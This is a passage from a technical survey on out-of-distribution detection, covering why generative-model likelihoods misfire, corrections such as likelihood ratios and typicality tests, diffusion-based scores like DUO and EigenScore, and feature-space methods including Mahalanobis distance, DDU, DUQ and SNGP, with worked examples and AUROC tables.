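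The samples form what information theorists call the *typical set*, the inputs whose log density is close to the average. On this account, house numbers resemble the centre of the Gaussian, and a detector should flag inputs whose density is unusually high or low. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) also starts from the observation that a model's typical set and its region of highest density may differ.

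Typicality can't be the whole explanation, because some unfamiliar images have ordinary densities. For the CIFAR-10 flow of Kamkari and colleagues, likelihood had an AUROC of 0.391 on photographs of faces, so the densities of the faces and the CIFAR-10 images overlapped heavily. A test for unusual densities would have trouble separating the two.

Kamkari and colleagues explain the small volume by *local intrinsic dimension*, the number of independent directions in which an input can vary while the model's density stays high. For example, a model of three features might have two clusters, one shaped like a pancake and the other like a needle. The pancake has a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and $10^{-6}$ in the third, and the needle has 1 in one direction and $10^{-6}$ in the other two. Even if only one sample in 100,000 comes from the needle, the density at its centre is ten times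 that at the pancake's centre, because the needle has a millionth of the pancake's volume.

If a region of image space is ten times thinner than the region of the training images in each of 100 directions, its volume is $10^{100}$ times smaller. It could then have a probability of only $10^{-90}$ and still be $10^{10}$ times denser than the training region. This explains why the model almost never generates such images despite giving them a high density. It also explains why the failure runs in only one direction. Images that vary in more directions than the training data would need a lot of probability to reach a high density, and the model would then generate them.

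Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, instead blame misestimation, meaning that the model assigns the wrong density to the unfamiliar images. If no CIFAR-10 photograph could also be an SVHN house number, the true density of house numbers under the CIFAR-10 distribution is zero, and a model that assigns them a high density has made an error.

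Kamkari and colleagues tested whether a better fit would help by comparing unfamiliar images with images the model had generated. The model's density is exactly right for its own samples, but a flow trained on clothing still assigned higher density to images of digits than to the clothing images it generated. Even a perfect fit doesn't guarantee that likelihood will detect unfamiliar inputs.

The two accounts are more compatible than they look. Training rewards high density at the training images and penalises density elsewhere only to the extent that it takes probability away from those images. A high-density region with a total probability of $10^{-90}$ takes away practically none, so a model can fit its training data extremely well and still be badly wrong about the density in that region.

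### Density depends on the choice of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, make a more basic objection, which applies even when the density is exactly right and there is only one feature. Suppose a feature $x$ between 0 and 1 has density $2x$. The density is 0.2 at $x=0.1$ and 1.8 at $x=0.9$, so a density rule would treat the first value as more unusual. Now record $z=x^2$ instead, which contains the same information. When an invertible function $f$ changes the coordinates, the new density is the old one divided by the local stretching:

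$$p_Z(f(x))=\frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}=\frac{2x}{2x}=1 .$$

Every value of $z$ has density 1, so none has low density. The function $x^2$ is this feature's *cumulative distribution function*, which gives the probability of a value no larger than $x$. Mapping any continuous variable through its own cumulative distribution function has the same effect, and a version of the method works for many features at once. Le Lan and Dinh also show how to choose coordinates that give each point almost any desired density, including densities that reverse the points' original ranking.

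Ordinary choices of coordinates can change which inputs have low density. The density of the logarithm of income is proportional to income times the density of income. If incomes of \$200,000 have a fifth of the density of incomes of \$20,000, they have twice the density after the data team takes logarithms. Camera settings and image processing change the coordinates of images in similar ways.

A density rule can also miss a rare group. In another of Le Lan and Dinh's examples, most pixels are nearly black, spread over a cube of colours with sides of length 10, and about one pixel in a thousand is white, within a cube with sides of length 1. (The printed formula has a misplaced exponent in the share of white pixels.) The black pixels occupy a thousand times the volume, so the two groups have the same density, and the rule would not flag the white pixels that a person would call unusual. In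 an audit, a small group of nearly identical patients could have the same density as a large and varied group, even though the classifier has seen very few patients from the small group.

This argument shows that a gap can't be defined as a region of low density, though it doesn't explain why models of pixel values assign higher density to house numbers in particular. The bins of the first section avoid the problem because the probability of a stated region doesn't change with the coordinates, but the auditor has to justify how the bins are drawn.

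### Correcting the likelihood

Most repairs either compare the density with a second quantity or ask whether it is typical. A *likelihood ratio* subtracts the log density under a background model $b$:

$$\log p(x)-\log b(x).$$

A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. Ren and colleagues (2019) trained the background model on distorted data, with the aim of cancelling properties that familiar and unfamiliar inputs share. Serrà and colleagues' *complexity correction* uses a standard image compressor instead. If $L(x)$ is the length of the compressed image in bits, the score is

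$$-\log_2 p(x)-L(x),$$

and a high value marks an image as unfamiliar. A smooth image has a high density but also compresses well, so the two effects partly cancel.

Kamkari and colleagues keep the plain likelihood but add a second threshold, accepting an image only if both its log density and its local intrinsic dimension are high enough. For a flow, they estimate the dimension by counting the independent directions in which a small change to the code noticeably changes the image. They use the training data to set the cut-off for "noticeably".

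The table gives the AUROC of each method in their experiments, which used the same flow for all methods in a row.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Complexity correction | Likelihood ratio | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Digits | 0.073 | 0.939 | 0.666 | 0.951 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.063 | 0.835 | 0.299 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.391 | 0.479 | 0.396 | 0.655 |
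| Digits | Clothing | 1.000 | 0.945 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.771 | 0.302 | 0.987 |
| House numbers | Faces | 0.996 | 0.639 | 0.099 | 0.996 |

The complexity correction fixes the well-known failures of plain likelihood but does worse in the last three rows, where plain likelihood already worked. The likelihood ratio does much worse there. Researchers often leave such easy cases out of their comparisons, which may be why they hadn't noticed this.

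The figures for two thresholds are somewhat optimistic. A detector with two thresholds has many possible settings for each false alarm rate, and Kamkari and colleagues report results for the best one. Finding it requires examples of the unfamiliar images, which a developer doesn't have. The best setting can also be one that doesn't use the dimension, which helps explain why the method never does worse than likelihood alone.

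A *typicality test* flags an input if its log density is too far from the average in either direction. For a group of $N$ inputs, it checks whether

$$\left|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i)+H\right|>\varepsilon,$$

where $H$ is the entropy, which equals minus the average log density of familiar inputs. *Density of states estimation* extends this to several statistics $T_j$ computed from a generative model, of which the likelihood can be one. In its simplest form, it fits a density $q_j$ to each statistic's values on familiar inputs and scores a new input by $-\sum_j\log q_j(T_j(x))$. A third method, WAIC, averages the log density over several models and subtracts its variance, so that disagreement between the models counts against an input.

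In a comparison over 12 pairs of image collections, these three methods had mean AUROCs of only 0.69 to 0.70. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved that no detector can be guaranteed to beat chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar inputs matter. This is because a useful detector must accept most familiar inputs, and the unfamiliar ones might all fall in the region it accepts. In a likelihood ratio, the background model makes the assumption explicit.

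### Diffusion models as detectors

Diffusion models, which can also estimate a density, have the same problem. In experiments by Kamkari and colleagues, a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.064 on house numbers, almost the same as the flow's.

Many detectors use *reconstruction error* instead. They add noise to the input, let the model remove it, and measure how far the result is from the original. If $D$ is the denoiser, $\sigma$ the noise level and $\epsilon$ standard normal noise, the score is

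$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,\lVert D(x+\sigma\epsilon)-x\rVert^2 .$$

High denoising error can flag unfamiliar images because the model has learned to restore only familiar ones, but it can miss unfamiliar images that are easy to denoise. For example, if a feature has mean 0 and variance 1 in the training data and the added noise has variance 1, the best denoiser halves the noisy value, and its average squared error is 0.50. For unfamiliar data with mean 0 and variance 0.25, the same denoiser's error is only 0.31, so the unfamiliar inputs look more familiar than the training data.

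Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, show that two terms determine the difference in error:

$$\text{error}_{\text{new}}-\text{error}_{\text{train}}=\underbrace{(e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{train}})}_{\text{difficulty}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\lVert D_{\text{new}}-D_{\text{train}}\rVert^2}_{\text{mismatch}} .$$

Here $e$ is the error of each data set under its own best denoiser. In the example, the difficulty term is $0.20-0.50=-0.30$ and the mismatch is 0.11, for a total of −0.19. The mismatch can't be negative, but it is too small to restore the right order if the new data are easy enough to denoise. Javid and colleagues measured both terms for house numbers, using models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of the difference in difficulty.

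This contradicts a claim in *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) that a model's denoising error is larger on average for unfamiliar inputs. The paper's proof compares two denoisers on the same unfamiliar data, and the one trained on those data has the lower error (0.20 against 0.31 in the example). A detector has to compare one denoiser's error on familiar and unfamiliar data, and the error can be lower on the unfamiliar data. Reconstruction error can still work well if a detector measures it differently. DDPM-OOD, a 2023 method that compares images using a separate pretrained network, reached 0.944 on CIFAR-10 against house numbers.

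EigenScore itself measures how uncertain the denoiser is. Many clean images could have produced a given noisy image $x_t$, and their covariance describes how much they differ. A known identity links this covariance to how strongly the denoiser's output responds to small changes in its input:

$$\mathrm{Cov}[x\mid x_t]=\sigma^2\,\frac{\partial D(x_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

The method estimates the largest eigenvalues of this matrix, which are the variances in the most uncertain directions. It adds them up at several noise levels and standardises the sums using the training data. A high total marks an input as unfamiliar.

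DUO combines reconstruction error with a similar measure of sensitivity, taken from a middle layer of the denoiser because later layers can weaken the signal. It nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions and records how the layer responds. If $z_R$ is the standardised reconstruction error and $z_J$ the standardised sensitivity, the score is

$$\gamma z_R+(1-\gamma)z_J .$$

DUO sets the weight $\gamma$ using only familiar images. It chooses the layer using rotated and flipped training images in place of unfamiliar ones.

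The table shows AUROCs from the comparison in *DUO*. The last column is the mean over all 12 pairs.

| Method | CIFAR-10 / house numbers | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 / faces | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality test | 0.714 | 0.558 | 0.538 | 0.464 | 0.701 |
| Density of states | 0.752 | 0.504 | 0.491 | 0.520 | 0.693 |
| WAIC | 0.760 | 0.476 | 0.502 | 0.530 | 0.698 |
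| DDPM-OOD | 0.944 | 0.618 | 0.462 | 0.496 | 0.817 |
| EigenScore | 0.810 | 0.880 | 0.642 | 0.427 | 0.838 |
| DUO | 0.986 | 0.876 | 0.657 | 0.544 | 0.897 |

DUO has the best mean AUROC and takes 0.28 seconds per image, compared with 9.5 for EigenScore. But DUO is barely better than guessing when the training data are CIFAR-100 and the unfamiliar images are faces. EigenScore's mean AUROC depends on its settings. Shoushtari and colleagues report 0.869 in their main comparison and 0.834 with the fixed settings of their later experiments. Most of the difference comes from the pairing of CIFAR-100 with faces, where EigenScore's AUROC falls from 0.700 to 0.448.

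### A gap between two clusters

These experiments mostly compare one collection of images with another, but an auditor often cares about a gap between regions that the training data cover well. An example shows how each score behaves in such a gap. Suppose inputs have 1,000 independent features with standard deviation 1. The first feature has mean −5 in half of the training data and 5 in the other half, and the others have mean 0. Of 10,000 training examples, very likely none has a first feature between −0.5 and 0.5. The gap inputs have a first feature of exactly 0, and their other features follow the same distribution as in the training data.

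Even the exact density detects these inputs poorly. Their density is about 80,000 times lower than that of a typical training example, a difference of 11 nats in log density. But ordinary variation in the 1,000 features gives the log density of familiar inputs a standard deviation of 22 nats. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs flags only 12% of the gap inputs, and the AUROC is 0.64. The gap would be obvious to an auditor who looked at the first feature alone.

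A typicality test that accepts 95% of familiar inputs does slightly worse, flagging about 8% of inputs from the gap, because it also checks for densities that are too high. It works much better on groups, since averaging over 100 inputs reduces the ordinary variation to 2.2 nats and makes a shift of 11 nats easy to detect. An auditor with 100 probes from one suspected gap could therefore test them together, provided that distortion by the generator doesn't also shift their densities. Density of states estimation can do better only if one of its statistics responds to the first feature, and WAIC helps only if its models assign different densities to inputs from the gap.

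A likelihood ratio can detect even single inputs from the gap if the background model treats the other 999 features exactly as the density model does, so that their variation cancels. A single Gaussian fitted to the same data does this. The gap inputs then score about 12 nats below the familiar ones, whose scores vary by less than 1 nat. A background trained on distorted images, or a compressor, would separate the gap inputs this well only if it happened to cancel the same variation. Intrinsic dimension doesn't help here, because the gap inputs vary in 999 directions and the training data in 1,000.

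Whether reconstruction error flags gap inputs depends on the noise level. For simplicity, suppose the first feature of every training example is exactly −5 or 5. With a noise level of 20, the noise hides which cluster an input came from, so the denoiser returns a value near 0. Along this feature, the typical error is then 1.2 for gap inputs and 4.8 for training examples, so the training examples would be flagged instead of the gap inputs. With a noise level of 1, the denoiser moves gap inputs to one of the clusters. Their typical error is 4.6, while the error for training examples is almost zero.

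The denoiser's uncertainty is a more reliable signal in this example. A noisy input near 0 could have come from either cluster, so the possible clean values differ widely. At a noise level of 1, the average variance of these values along the first feature is about 4 for gap inputs and almost zero for training examples. Javid and colleagues prove that gap inputs of this kind have higher average total variance than training examples at every noise level, although the difference almost vanishes when the noise is strong. EigenScore and DUO both keep only the few largest eigenvalues, so they can miss the gap if the denoiser is more uncertain about other features. The proof also applies to the output of an ideal denoiser, while DUO measures a middle layer of a trained one.

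The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 pair is probably the benchmark closest to such a gap, since both datasets consist of everyday photographs with similar pixel statistics. When CIFAR-10 is the training data, the typicality test, density of states and WAIC perform close to chance, while EigenScore and DUO reach 0.88. EigenScore and DUO drop to about 0.65 when CIFAR-100 is the training data, possibly because its greater variety leaves fewer photographs that look unfamiliar.

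Aithal and colleagues found that diffusion models smooth over the space between clusters of training data and generate samples there, so a detector built on such a model may fail to flag inputs from the gap. Before relying on a diffusion model as a detector, an auditor should generate many samples from it and check whether any fall in the suspected gap.

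## Measuring uncertainty by distance and density in feature space

A density model of pixels has to account for every detail of an image, including the many that don't affect its class. In the example at the end of the last section, inputs from the gap stood out on one feature, but ordinary variation in the other 999 hid them. A trained classifier tends to filter out such variation. If one of its layers kept only the feature that matters, the training data would form clusters around −5 and 5 in that layer, and an input at 0 would be easy to flag. Many detectors therefore work in feature space, comparing the network's representation of a new input with those of its training examples.

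Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020) give another reason in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*: a density model of the inputs is independent of the classifier, so it can't reflect how well that classifier generalises. A layer can discard information about the input but can't add any, so inputs that differ in an early layer may look alike in a later one. In their experiments, density scores from early layers were more likely to flag new data. Most methods, however, use the *penultimate layer*, the last one before the logits. Its output for an input $x$ is the feature vector $f(x)$.

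### Scoring a feature vector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a score that works with any trained classifier:

1. Compute the feature vectors of all training examples.
2. Average them within each class $c$ to get the class mean $\mu_c$.
3. Compute one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, using each vector's deviation from its own class mean.
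4. Score a new input by its squared *Mahalanobis distance* to the nearest class:

$$D(x)=\min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c).$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ measures each deviation relative to the usual spread in that direction. A high score means a low density under the nearest class's Gaussian. If each class's features follow a Gaussian with a shared covariance, the class probabilities have the form of a softmax, but a softmax classifier need not have Gaussian features.

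Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test that rejected the Gaussian assumption for every class. Their score avoids it. They rescale every feature vector to length one and measure the distance $r_k$ from a new input to its $k$-th nearest training example. This is the distance that the earlier test for probes used, here in the classifier's own features. It also estimates density. A ball that just reaches the $k$-th of $n$ training examples holds about $k/n$ of the probability, and with $m$ features the rescaled vectors lie on a surface with $m-1$ dimensions, so

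$$\hat p(x)\approx\frac{k}{n\,c\,r_k^{\,m-1}},$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on $m$.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (DDU), the method of Mukhoti and colleagues, gives each class its own covariance. After training, it fits a Gaussian to each class's feature vectors in a single pass and adds them up:

$$q(x)=\sum_c \pi_c\,\mathcal N\bigl(f(x);\,\mu_c,\Sigma_c\bigr),$$

where $\pi_c$ is the class's share of the training examples. If $q(x)$ is below a threshold set on the training data, the method flags the input as unfamiliar. Otherwise it looks at the entropy of the softmax probabilities, and a high entropy marks the input as familiar but ambiguous.

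A small example shows how the scores can differ. Suppose there are two features and four training examples per class. Class A's examples are at $(\pm1,\pm1)$ and class B's are at $(20\pm7,\pm1)$, so no example has a first feature between 1 and 13. The first feature has variance 1 in class A and 49 in class B, which makes the shared variance 25. The second feature has variance 1 in both classes.

An input at $(5,0)$, in the gap, has a squared Mahalanobis distance of $5^2/25=1$ to class A and $15^2/25=9$ to class B, so its score is 1. Class A's own examples score $1/25+1=1.04$, so by this measure the input in the gap is slightly more familiar than they are. A softmax classifier based on the same Gaussians would assign the input to class A with a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-4})=0.98$.

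With separate covariances, the squared distances are 25 to class A and $225/49\approx4.6$ to class B, and the density is

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1}{2\pi}e^{-12.5}+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1}{2\pi\cdot7}e^{-2.3}\approx0.0011.$$

The table adds an input at $(10,0)$. The last column gives the distance to the nearest other training example, without rescaling.

| Input | Mahalanobis score | DDU density | Nearest-neighbour distance |
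|---|---|---|---|
| Class A example | 1.04 | 0.029 | 2.0 |
| Class B example | 2.96 | 0.0042 | 2.0 |
| Gap, at (5, 0) | 1.00 | 0.0011 | 4.1 |
| Gap, at (10, 0) | 4.00 | 0.0041 | 3.2 |

Suppose the auditor sets each threshold so that it just accepts all eight training examples. The Mahalanobis score then misses the input at $(5,0)$, because class B's wide spread inflates the shared covariance. DDU flags both inputs, but it only barely flags the one at $(10,0)$, because class B's Gaussian extends well into the gap. The nearest-neighbour distance flags both clearly, but only with $k=1$. With $k=2$, the class B examples at $(27,\pm1)$ have a distance of 14, so a threshold that accepts them would also accept both inputs.

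### Distance scores on real images

Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and tested it on house numbers. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.899 for the classifier's confidence. Changing each image slightly to make it look more familiar before scoring it, and combining scores from several layers, raised the AUROC to 0.991. The layer weights come from a detector trained on validation examples, which Mukhoti and colleagues describe as tuning on held-out OOD data. Lee and colleagues report that tuning on familiar data alone also works, but 0.939 is the safer estimate for a gap from which nobody has examples.

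Sun and colleagues compared the scores on the same ordinarily trained classifiers. The table gives FPR@95.

| Classifier | Unfamiliar images | Confidence | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 59.7% | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| | Average of five collections | 57.7% | 37.9% | 29.2% |
| ImageNet | Textures | 68.0% | 55.8% | 10.9% |
| | Places | 74.0% | 98.4% | 78.2% |
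| | Average of four collections | 67.0% | 87.4% | 54.7% |

Nearest neighbours do better on average, but on ImageNet their advantage over confidence comes entirely from the textures collection. On the other three collections, confidence does slightly better, averaging 66.6% against 68.9% for nearest neighbours. Training the network with a *contrastive* loss helped much more, lowering the nearest-neighbour average from 54.7% to 38.5%. This loss pulls examples of the same class together in feature space and pushes different classes apart.

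Rescaling the vectors to length one lowered FPR@95 by 61 percentage points in the contrastively trained ImageNet network. Familiar images tend to have longer feature vectors than unfamiliar ones, so without rescaling, two familiar images can be farther apart than a familiar image and an unfamiliar one. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that vector length also distorts the Mahalanobis score, which lets unfamiliar images with short vectors pass as familiar. When the vectors were rescaled before the Gaussians were fitted, the Mahalanobis score beat nearest neighbours in every comparison in the paper. The earlier ranking therefore reflects how researchers prepared the features more than it reflects the scores themselves.

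Rescaling can also hide a gap. In the two-class example, it moves both inputs from the gap to $(1,0)$, which is 0.037 from the nearest example of class B. Every training example is farther than that from its own nearest neighbour. Rescaling hides this gap because it removes the vectors' lengths, and the gap lies along their direction. An auditor can compute the score with and without rescaling and inspect the inputs on which the two scores disagree.

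Features from large pretrained models usually work better. In Sun and colleagues' tests of a vision transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet, the average FPR@95 over the same four collections was 38.0% with nearest neighbours and 63.2% with the unscaled Mahalanobis score. Distance scores also worked well with CLIP's features in the NPOS experiments. But pretraining makes the score harder to interpret. If a team fine-tunes such a model on photographs of dogs, a drawing of a dog may be far from all the team's images but resemble thousands of pretraining images. The distance correctly shows a gap in the team's data, but the model may still handle the drawing well.

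### Feature collapse

All of these scores fail if the network gives an unseen input the same features as its training data. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, call this *feature collapse*. Recall the classifier whose two classes occupy the intervals from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2. Two ReLU units are enough to compute the feature

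$$h(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(4x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(4x-1)-1,$$

which rises from −1 at $x=-0.25$ to 1 at $x=0.25$ and is constant on either side. It separates the classes perfectly. But $x=0.5$ gets the value 1, like every training example of the right-hand class, and so does $x=100$. Three quarters of the gap between the classes has disappeared, and no score computed from $h$ can recover it.

Ordinary training doesn't prevent this, because the loss depends only on how well the network separates the classes. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, demonstrate the problem with two clusters of points in a plane. An unconstrained network mapped the whole plane almost onto a line, and it placed a point far from both clusters among the features of one class.

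Collapse can be harmless. If a bird classifier ignores the background, it gives a waterbird on grass the same features as a waterbird on water and classifies it correctly. Collapse is dangerous when the classifier relies on the background. It then gives the waterbird on grass the features of a landbird, so its answer is wrong and the input looks familiar.

### Preserving distances

To prevent collapse, developers can require that distances in feature space roughly follow distances between inputs. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, state this as a *bi-Lipschitz* condition. For all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

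$$L_1\,d(x,x')\le\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert\le L_2\,d(x,x'),$$

with $0<L_1<L_2$. The lower bound keeps different inputs apart, which rules out collapse. The upper bound keeps small changes in the input from causing large jumps in the features, which would hurt generalisation.

Networks with *residual connections* offer a simple way to approximate this. Each block adds its input to its output, so it computes $x+g(x)$ instead of $g(x)$. Suppose $g$ never stretches a distance by more than a factor $\alpha<1$. Two inputs at distance $d$ start out $d$ apart, and $g$ can bring them closer by at most $\alpha d$, so they remain at least $(1-\alpha)d$ apart. By the same argument, they end up at most $(1+\alpha)d$ apart. Over $B$ blocks, the bounds become

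$$L_1=(1-\alpha)^B,\qquad L_2=(1+\alpha)^B .$$

*Spectral normalisation* limits how much a layer can stretch distances. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ stretches distances by at most a factor of $W$'s largest singular value. During training, the method repeatedly estimates this value and scales $W$ down whenever the estimate exceeds a chosen limit.

The guarantee is weak in practice. With ten blocks and $\alpha=0.9$, $L_1$ is $10^{-10}$ and $L_2$ is about 613, so the condition allows distances to collapse almost completely. Mukhoti and colleagues set the limit for each layer to 3 in their experiments on digits, and the proof gives no lower bound at that value. Liu and colleagues add that strictly preserving distances is impossible when a network has fewer features than pixels, and probably undesirable, because a very tight limit pushes each block towards returning its input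 unchanged.

Another problem is that the theory assumes a distance that reflects meaningful differences, but spectral normalisation uses ordinary distance between pixel values. Moving a bird slightly to one side can change the pixels more than adding a small tumour to an X-ray does. Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020) describe a network with two inputs, only one of which affects the label. The network should flag an extreme value of the other input if it is a medical measurement, but ignore it if it is the temperature on a distant planet. The training labels are the same in both cases, so someone who knows the field has to decide whether the input matters.

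Experiments show the benefit of residual connections more clearly than that of spectral normalisation. In the 2021 paper, one method's AUROC on CIFAR-10 against house numbers rose from 0.498 to 0.959 with the bi-Lipschitz constraint, and another's from 0.876 to 0.958. But the unconstrained versions also used an older network design without residual connections. Mukhoti and colleagues tested the two changes separately. With DDU's density as the score, a residual network reached 0.961 without spectral normalisation and 0.979 with it, while the older design reached 0.893 without it and 0.896 with it. The older design was also less accurate on familiar images, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of residual connections.

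### DUQ and SNGP

Before DDU, two methods built distance into the classifier's last layer. *Deterministic uncertainty quantification* (DUQ), from the 2020 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues, replaces the softmax with one centre $e_c$ per class and computes

$$K_c(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c f(x)-e_c\rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $W_c$ is a learned matrix, $n$ the length of $e_c$ and $\sigma$ a distance scale. The class with the largest $K_c$ is the answer. Unlike softmax probabilities, the values don't have to sum to one, so they can all be close to zero for an unfamiliar input.

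To prevent collapse, DUQ adds the penalty

$$\lambda\Bigl[\bigl\lVert\nabla_x\textstyle\sum_c K_c\bigr\rVert^2-1\Bigr]^2,$$

which grows if the output reacts either too strongly or too weakly to small changes in the input. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, DUQ had an AUROC of 0.927 with the penalty and 0.861 without it, compared with 0.906 for an ordinary network. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.2%. The penalty acts on only one direction at each input, so the network could still ignore changes in all the others, and van Amersfoort and colleagues call their own explanation of why it works speculative. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) replaces the penalty with a network whose design guarantees both bounds.

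Liu, Lin and Padhy (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, introduced the *spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process* (SNGP). It uses spectral normalisation and replaces the last layer with a *Gaussian process*, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training examples. The similarity to example $i$ is

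$$k_i=\exp\left(-\tfrac12\lVert f(x)-f(x_i)\rVert^2\right),$$

and the uncertainty has the form $1-k^{\top}Vk$, where $V$ is a matrix computed from the training data. With a single noise-free example, $V=1$ and the uncertainty is $1-e^{-d^2}$ at distance $d$. That is 0 at the example, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2.

The exact calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of examples, so SNGP approximates it with a fixed number of random features. With enough training data, this approximation can make SNGP confident in regions the data miss. In the 2021 paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues used one-dimensional data with no examples between −3 and 3. SNGP was very uncertain in this gap when trained on 1,000 examples, but with a million it was as certain there as at the data. This happens because the approximation has a fixed number of weights, and enough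 data determines them, leaving little uncertainty anywhere. Their own method, DUE, instead summarises the training set by a small number of learned stand-in points, and it stayed uncertain in the gap with a million examples. The earlier advice to test a method on a withheld gap therefore applies to SNGP too, especially with large data sets.

DUQ also fails to distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that an ambiguous digit lies between two class centres, so it appears far from both, as would an input unlike any training example. DDU avoids this by measuring unfamiliarity with feature density and ambiguity with softmax entropy.

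### DDU and deep ensembles

A *deep ensemble* consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights, like the five in the earlier one-dimensional example. Inputs are scored by the entropy of the averaged probabilities or by the mutual information. Ensembles are the usual baseline, but five networks take about five times the computation of one. In the DUQ experiments, adding networks raised AUROC on house numbers only slightly, from 0.926 with three networks to 0.933 with five, 0.941 with ten and 0.942 with fifteen.

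Mukhoti and colleagues compared the methods using the same residual design, averaged over 25 runs. The table gives AUROCs.

| Method | CIFAR-10 / house numbers | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 / house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.774 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | did not converge |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.857 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.875 |
| Five networks, entropy of the average | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.795 |
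| Five networks, mutual information | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.770 |

With CIFAR-10 as the training data, DDU matches the ensemble on house numbers and comes close on CIFAR-100, using one network instead of five. Its advantage in the last column is largely due to training, because plain softmax entropy reached 0.854 with the same spectrally normalised network.

The results are much weaker on ImageNet-O, a collection of photographs of unfamiliar objects that earlier classifiers had labeled with high confidence. DDU had an AUROC of 0.594 with one network design and 0.632 with a larger one. Mutual information over three networks gave 0.555 and 0.580, and softmax entropy was no better than guessing. Good performance on house numbers therefore doesn't carry over to inputs that are easily confused with familiar ones.

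Ensembles can also fail to detect a region without training data, even in a simple problem. On a standard test with two crescent-shaped classes in a plane, the networks all learned nearly the same diagonal boundary between the crescents, so their predictions differed only along that boundary and the ensemble had low uncertainty everywhere else. DUQ, SNGP and DDU had low uncertainty only near the data.

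### Whether density tracks the amount of data

A measure of epistemic uncertainty should fall as the training set grows. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this by training networks on 10%, 20% and all of CIFAR-10. The average log density of the test images rose from −1,715 to −1,290 to −325, which indicates falling uncertainty. An ensemble's mutual information fell from 0.46 to 0.22 to 0.05, while softmax entropy showed no steady trend (0.32, 0.23 and 0.27).

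This is what a measure of missing data should do, but part of the rise probably comes from better-fitted Gaussians. At 10%, each class has only 500 images, fewer than the network's 512 features. A covariance matrix fitted to so few examples describes new ones badly, so the density of test images would rise with more data even if the features stayed the same. Each network also has its own features, and density depends on the choice of coordinates, so the raw values aren't strictly comparable. The averages also cover the whole test set rather than a particular gap. A more useful test for an audit would be to add examples from one gap and check whether inputs from that gap move up in the ranking relative to other held-out inputs.

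In a second experiment, which comes closer to what an auditor needs, low density marked places where more data helped. The experiment used *active learning*, in which a method repeatedly chooses which unlabelled examples people should label next. Starting from 20 labelled digits, DDU chose the unlabelled digits with the lowest density and reached 90% accuracy with 160 labels. Choosing by softmax entropy took 245 labels, and choosing by an ensemble's mutual information took 155. When the pool contained 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one, DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while softmax entropy never got above about 50% because it kept choosing ambiguous digits.

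### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A detector can recognise unfamiliar inputs but still predict errors poorly. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested classifiers on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five strengths. They also tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene, on data that included simulated drives with a setting sun and increasing rain. The table gives each method's AUROC, the chance that it assigns more uncertainty to a wrong answer than to a right one.

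| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Corrupted street scenes | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU density | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

DDU's density does worse than softmax entropy in every test, and slightly worse than guessing on the simulated drives. Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP is the only single-network method that consistently beats softmax entropy, although the two are practically tied on the drives. They attribute SNGP's better results to computing uncertainty from its predictions, which density methods don't use.

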